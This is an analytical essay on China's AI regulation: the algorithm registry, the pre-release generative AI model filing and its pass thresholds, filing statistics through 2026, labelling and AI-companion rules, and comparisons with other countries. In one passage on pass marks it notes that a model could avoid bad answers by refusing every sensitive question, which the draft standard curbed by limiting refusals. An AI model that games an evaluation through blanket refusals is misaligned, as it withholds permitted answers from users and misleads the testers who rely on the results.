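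Officials receive much more information than the public entry contains, as Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual. The form has fields for the name and source of every training dataset, whether open-source or built by the company. Companies also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their security self-assessment. Sheehan attributes the omission of these details from the public entry to concern about trade secrets. Sheehan and Du found that the registry apparently does not give the government access to the algorithms themselves or their code, although some observers had assumed it did.

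The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is nearly the opposite of China's. It covers algorithms that public bodies use, and it became mandatory for central government in February 2024. Every organisation fills in the same template, which covers the model, data, risks and human review, and almost all of it is public in a searchable database. But no regulator checks the records, and an organisation that leaves out a tool can still use it. By 2025 the register held about eighty records.

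Pi and colleagues examined the public record for a police tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. The record, published in 2022, lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to complete an impact assessment before the tool goes into use. In 2025 the assessment was still missing, and the record did not show that the police had put the project on hold. A detailed public record can evidently stay out of date for years if nobody has to maintain it. The Chinese rules set deadlines for updates, but outsiders can't check whether companies' confidential files are more accurate.

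Taken together, the registry's entries are informative, even though individual ones can be poor. By November 2025 the Chinese registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, about three quarters of which had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. The registry began with recommendation algorithms, but about 87 percent of its entries now concern generative AI.

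### A second filing for generative AI

After the Interim Measures, officials kept the existing algorithm filing and added another for generative AI, which Chinese lawyers call the "large model" filing. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several lawyers who had guided companies through the large model filing, and it compared their accounts with official documents. The lawyers described the ordinary algorithm filing as largely a formality and the model filing as much harder.

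| | Ordinary algorithm filing | Generative AI model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch |
| Additional documents | None | Service agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords, test questions |
| Contact with officials | Online | Online, plus consultation with the local CAC office |
| Review | Check for completeness | Repeated testing of the model |
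| Legal basis | Recommendation Provisions | No article that sets out the testing |

A company usually completes the ordinary filing first. If it offers generative AI to the public, it then prepares additional documents and creates test accounts so that the provincial CAC office can question the model before release. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. There is no official description of what they test, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the main focus to be politically and legally sensitive content. The CAC seems to stay in contact with companies after release, much as it does with social media platforms.

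Beyond this outline, the accounts conflict. Lawyers disagreed about whether a company starts the model filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward documents to Beijing, and some had heard that the CAC uses outside testing agencies. Industry insiders also reported that officials sometimes demand the filing for products meant only for businesses. The accounts may differ because practice varies between provinces or changes from one month to the next.

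The procedure apparently grew out of improvisation. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. In the summer of 2023, officials fell back on a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police and which lawyers nicknamed "security assessment 2.0". After the final Interim Measures came out, the CAC took over alone and the model filing replaced the assessment.

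### The pass mark

In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published a draft standard for generative AI that required each training dataset to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content and models to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of prompts on sensitive topics such as ideology, politics, race and gender. A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, followed in 2025. Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark used in practice for the model filing. It also covers monitoring outputs and managing risks after release.

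The example below uses invented sample sizes and the draft's two thresholds, which the final standard may not have kept. A company checks 5,000 items from each of its two training datasets and tests its chatbot with 1,000 sensitive prompts.

| Test | Draft threshold | Company's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | Under 4% objectionable | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | Pass |
| Dataset B | Under 4% objectionable | 225 of 5,000 (4.5%) | Fail |
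| Answers | Over 90% acceptable | 880 of 1,000 (88%) | Fail |

Mixing the two datasets would not help. Together they contain 3.75 percent objectionable material, but the draft applies the limit to each dataset separately, so the company has to clean or drop dataset B. It also needs at least 901 acceptable answers out of 1,000, because the share must exceed 90 percent. If it retrains the model and gets 915, it passes.

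A model could most easily avoid bad answers by refusing every sensitive question, so the draft also limited how often a model may refuse. A model just below the pass mark could also pass by chance. One that gives acceptable answers 89.5 percent of the time in the long run would pass more than a quarter of tests using random samples of 1,000 prompts. If a company could retest until it passed, the threshold would in effect be slightly lower, which is one reason for officials to run their own tests.

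The passing model in the example still gave 85 unacceptable answers. The draft tolerated that failure rate, but the Interim Measures do not. Under Article 9, the company remains responsible for what its chatbot produces, so it can still be punished after the product passes the test and is released.

### Registration or licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether registration amounted to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, said lawyers had observed that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launching. Sheehan wrote that officials had begun to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

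The law as written supports Zhang's view, since it describes a filing made after launch and checked only for completeness. But the lawyers interviewed said that officials test public chatbots before release and can keep them offline, which supports Sheehan's view for those products. The interviews also suggest how Zhang's lawyers could have been right about their own clients, since many products need only the ordinary filing, which is close to a formality.

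Some of the agreement with Sheehan is less independent than it seems. He commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article. Pi and colleagues, who call the Chinese system "pre-market approval", cite his work and rely mainly on public documents, and they acknowledge that they could not observe how officials verify what companies submit. Still, lawyers who handled actual filings reported the test accounts and repeated corrections, which are hard to reconcile with simple registration.

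The model filing is therefore better described as a licence, although it works differently from an ordinary one. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail; it changes the model and tries again, possibly for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside knows how many companies are stuck or have given up. These companies also have no formal refusal to contest.

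The consequences of skipping the process are also those of a licensing system. According to Pi and colleagues, a company without a filing may be unable to launch its product, have it taken down, or face fines or, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. Shenzhen has also encouraged registration by offering subsidies of up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm.

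### The count, and a simpler procedure

Generative AI services completed 64 model filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace has since increased, and the total reached 988 by June 30, 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives the total for February 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the October figures.

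| Date | Model filings completed | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The main simplification, shown in the right-hand column, is that a company building an application on somebody else's filed model, for instance through a programming interface, does not have to file that model again. Instead, it registers the application with the local CAC office, a lighter procedure that Pi and colleagues describe as record-keeping without prior substantive approval. In the first ten months of 2026, companies registered 520 applications this way and completed the full filing for 497 services. Once online, a product must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

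These totals can't be used to calculate a pass rate. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried a report that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. But models for research or internal use need no filing, and one model can support several services. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, cited by Bit Wise, counted 305 models, about 45 percent of them successfully filed. That share isn't a pass rate either, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them.

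Officials have also tried to speed up the full filing. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering reserving thorough review for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the procedure and reduce companies' compliance costs. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's authorities have since introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time to two months.

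The model filing has also spread to new kinds of products. Seven services that run generative AI on mobile phones completed the filing in July and August 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Three more followed in September and October, along with one service for human-like interaction.

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a single online system for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, which it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The original algorithm registry site closed the same day. The public can look up filings in the new system. Pi and colleagues had found that, until at least late 2025, filings were available only as batches of Word documents that readers had to download and compile themselves. In the announcement, the CAC does not promise to publish datasets or self-assessments,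 and it does not change how models are tested.

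## What the series of narrow rules teaches other governments

Sheehan argued in 2023 that other governments could learn from the design of China's rules without sharing their purpose. A disclosure form or a model test can serve censorship in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. He thought the rules could show other regulators which measures are technically feasible and which are pointless. At the time, American politicians tended either to dismiss the rules as meaningless, because the party can ignore them, or to cite them as proof that the United States was falling behind.

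He described several features that another government might copy. China chose to regulate AI through algorithms rather than through training data, computing power or the behaviour of finished products. It built a registry that later regulations could reuse, which he compared to scaffolding. Its officials learned about the technology by dealing with companies. It issued narrow rules, corrected them quickly and expected to build a general AI law on them.

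In June 2026, Sheehan also argued in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China had had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up with the United States in that time. He gave part of the credit to the way China regulates, which Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible". He was responding to an order President Trump had just signed, which set up voluntary government tests of powerful AI models 30 days before release. Two weeks before signing it, Trump had cancelled a 90-day version, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

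### What the later rules reused

Two regulations issued since 2023 provide a test of the claim about reuse. The first is the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025. It applies to companies that the three earlier regulations already cover, and it adds detail to the labelling duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Providers must put a hidden label identifying the company and the item in each file's metadata (the descriptive information stored with the file).

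Social media platforms must then look for that label. If someone uploads an AI-made video with the label intact, the platform marks the post as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, the platform warns that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-generated. A large exception is that a provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months.

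The second regulation covers AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes a full translation. Both regulations use the registry, and both add to it:

| | Labelling rules, 2025 | AI-companion rules, 2026 |
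|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Companies include labelling materials when they file | Providers file, and officials verify the filings every year |
| Security assessment | Companies include the same materials | Required at launch, after major changes, and above 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| App stores | Check the labelling materials of generative AI apps | Check assessments and filings |
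| Main additions | Metadata labels and detection by platforms | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, a reminder after two hours' use, and a testing "sandbox" |

The filing requirement did carry over, much as Sheehan predicted. It also reaches further than before, because the companion rules do not limit it to services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities. Read literally, they require a filing even for a chatbot that talks to only one person at a time.

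But reuse does not prove that the registry is useful. Sheehan himself wrote in 2023 that the information it collects might or might not help regulators, and a ministry can copy a filing requirement into a new regulation even if nobody learned much from the old filings.

The decision to organize the rules around algorithms has held up less well. The labelling rules cover files and the platforms that distribute them, while the companion rules cover a kind of relationship, "continuous emotional interaction", whatever algorithm produces it. Registering each algorithm separately also increased the number of filings for a single app. A government that wanted a registry today could reasonably register products instead.

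### What the regulators learned

CAC officials reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met AI companies in 2022 to discuss the companies' filings, so company representatives had to rely on "metaphors and simplified language". Four years later, Sheehan said that officials understood the technology much better after years of designing tests and reviewing results. He says this has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

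The faster filings of 2025 and 2026 fit this account, but they could have other explanations. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, say officials streamlined the process because they did not want to damage China's competitiveness. The Carnegie Endowment paper on China's policy cycles suggests that officials may also fear chatbots less than they once did. A chatbot gives each answer to one user, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does far less damage than a post that goes viral. Officials could have relaxed for either reason without becoming more expert. All three explanations come from Sheehan or his think tank, and none includes a measure of what regulators know.

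The companion rules are a more direct test, with mixed results. The CAC's December 2025 draft required a human to take over a conversation when the user clearly raised self-harm. Jeremy Daum, a scholar cited by Singer and Sheehan, objected that a stranger suddenly joining what the user thought was a private conversation could make matters worse. The draft also required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. Almost all the companies rely on such data, and Singer and Sheehan expected officials to soften or remove the provision.

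Officials revised the draft within four months. The final text drops the requirement for a human to take over, although providers must still help a user in danger and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It limits the consent requirement to sensitive personal information. It also exempts customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants that do not involve continuous emotional interaction, which the draft's broad definition might have covered.

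The same thing had happened to the generative AI draft in 2023. Four years of meetings had not stopped officials from proposing requirements that companies would struggle to meet. Officials may have learned less than Sheehan thinks, or they may publish strict drafts to find out what companies would find difficult. In either case, they found many of the problems through consultation, which other governments already use.

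Some of the expertise also comes from outside the CAC. Regulations now leave many definitions to technical standards, which a committee called TC260 writes with the help of companies and scholars. One member, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, proposed a test for chatbots' "emotional interaction" that is much more precise than anything in the regulation. At least two of three things must be true: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results change its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style.

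Officials can get this kind of experience without a compulsory registry. Sheehan gives the American example of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body whose technical staff have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models for security risks.

### The general law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. China had spent much of the 2000s and early 2010s issuing narrow internet regulations before it brought them together in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and he expected AI regulation to follow the same course more quickly.

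By August 2023, scholars were already discussing an expert proposal for an AI law in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). But the government put off its own plans for one while it concentrated on helping Chinese companies catch up, and made smaller changes to existing rules instead. One of these was a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the new Article 20 calls for the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

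China's 2026 plans for a national AI law are ambiguous. On 11 May the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, listed the subject only as a preparatory project, which others would research and draft and legislators would consider if circumstances allowed. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. China still had no national AI law the next day, when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise.

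Sheehan was therefore wrong about the date, though not necessarily about the sequence. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that China was still making narrow rules first and leaving a unified law for later. He said the right moment depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the record of existing regulation. But nobody can say when these conditions have been met. If the general law can always be postponed, it is hard to disprove the claim that narrow rules prepare the way for it. Narrow rules may even delay it, since each one deals with the most urgent problem of the moment.

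Zhi wants lawmakers to move the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law, so that these requirements carry more authority.

The best case for a general AI law comes from complaints about the narrow ones. In October 2026 Zhejiang University published an expert draft of such a law. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. These problems are predictable when one regulation is added to another. A small company with a companion app may now have to deal with an algorithm filing, a model filing, a security assessment, labelling materials and an app store's checks, and a single law could at least combine the forms.

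Zhi argues that AI is used in such different ways that a law covering all of them would end up as vague principles. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan similarly argues for "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology develop and steps in quickly once a concrete risk appears. This approach works best for harms that are visible early and can be reversed.

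The EU's AI Act contains nearly the same labelling duty as China's rules, which allows a rough comparison. Article 50 requires labels that people can understand and labels that machines can read. It was due to apply from August 2026, eleven months after China's rules. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that companies cannot comply just by adding a label at the end. In AI-assisted fact-checking, for example, editors revise a text repeatedly and the model's output varies, so nobody can reliably track which parts came from the model. China's narrow approach put a labelling rule into force sooner, but a narrow law would face the same difficulty in tracing heavily edited text.

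### Catching up under heavier rules

Sheehan credits China's catching up to research talent, capital, computing power and large companies such as Alibaba that can build at scale. He does not claim that regulation helped, and he acknowledges its drawbacks. After 2023 some companies waited several months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

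His evidence cannot show how far Chinese companies would have got under lighter rules, and officials were also easing the rules during those years. Since a model has to be filed only before its public release, a laboratory could improve it for as long as it liked before filing. Any harm from the rules would therefore be more likely to show up in delayed products, abandoned projects and start-ups that never found investors than in the quality of China's best models.

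There are some signs of that damage. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, just as the company DeepSeek was making Chinese AI look stronger than ever. The Carnegie Endowment paper attributes the fall to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, but does not say how much each contributed.

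Sheehan also wrote that over the previous year American companies had regained some of their advantage, thanks to more capital and computing power. If these explain the American recovery, they probably explain most of China's earlier gains too, which would mean regulation had little effect either way. This undercuts Trump's reason for cancelling the 90-day order, since China's requirements are far heavier than anything in it. It is less reassuring for a smaller country without a company like Alibaba, where a delay of several months might put the only serious local developer out of business.

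The companion rules had a different kind of drawback, because some users lost AI characters they were attached to. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Both shut down user-built characters around the July deadline, after about ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same on 30 June. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes people mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others who had come to see a character as a lover. Some parents of young children were relieved.

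The regulation does not ban such characters for adults. It forbids services from inducing emotional dependence and leaves companies to work out what "continuous emotional interaction" means. The largest companies chose the safest interpretation, while smaller apps kept running. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app. In July, Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that it "may" require age verification. Flexible wording is convenient for regulators, but here it caused many users a sudden loss and may have moved others to less careful services.

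### Discretion, vagueness and the state

China's model filing process depends heavily on official discretion, and companies that fail to get approval receive no formal refusal they could challenge. Courts in many other countries would probably not allow this, particularly when the test concerns political speech. Just Security's article urges the United States to treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right but not to copy China's approach, because the two countries' politics, institutions and speech environments are too different.

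California regulates companion chatbots differently. Its law, SB 243, also requires reminders to take a break and referrals to suicide prevention services, but relies largely on transparency and users' right to sue for damages. Singer and Sheehan suggest that lawsuits may work better for continuing harms to individuals, and detailed technical requirements for larger threats. A legislature could also keep the Chinese idea of a test before release and add published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. This would meet the legal objection but reduce some of the speed and flexibility that Sheehan admires.

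A more basic objection is that the rules protect citizens from companies but not from the state. Sheehan (2022) raised it himself in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, writing that China's record of mass surveillance makes it tempting to see the rules as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses. He replied that anyone who wants to compete or cooperate with China still needs to understand them, which is a good reason to study the rules but not to copy them.

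Later measures have made the objection stronger. China's planned digital identity system would give companies less information about their users and the government more. The companion rules forbid providers to pass users' conversations to third parties without consent, "except as otherwise provided by law", which leaves room for the authorities to obtain them. The rules also require companies to notice when a user is in emotional distress, so companies hold records of that distress and have little power to refuse them to the police. The requirement might be a reasonable safeguard in a country with independent courts and strict limits on official access.

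Sheehan's separation of structure from content is weakest when applied to the registry. The registry gives officials a great deal of information and the public very little, a design built for a state that does not expect citizens to check its work. Another country could publish more and cover government algorithms too, but that would be a different tool.

Some of the duties are also too vague to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites the requirement to "actively transmit positive energy" and contrasts it with the option to turn off recommendations, which platforms did add. The Interim Measures included a general call to prevent addiction to AI, but Singer and Sheehan say no details or enforcement followed.

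Officials have responded mainly with technical standards, which can turn a general duty into something an engineer can check. In 2023 the standard that explained how to test a chatbot came months after the regulation. In 2025 the labelling rules and a mandatory national standard appeared almost together, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* notes, and both took effect on the same day. Singer and Sheehan warn, however, that combining regulations with standards could also produce vague laws with overly prescriptive compliance demands. Standards also cannot make every duty testable. A company can test whether a file contains a label, but it is hard to imagine a sensible way to measure positive energy.

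Finally, rules designed for public content may miss dangers from models that the public never uses. For years "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content. The companion rules also address psychological harm in private conversations, but they still apply only to services offered to the public. They don't cover a company that uses a powerful model itself, for instance to look for weaknesses in other people's software.

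Trump's order dealt with this kind of danger more directly. It responded to the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, although its tests are voluntary and also take place shortly before public release. Chinese leaders have called for a system to supervise AI safety. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.
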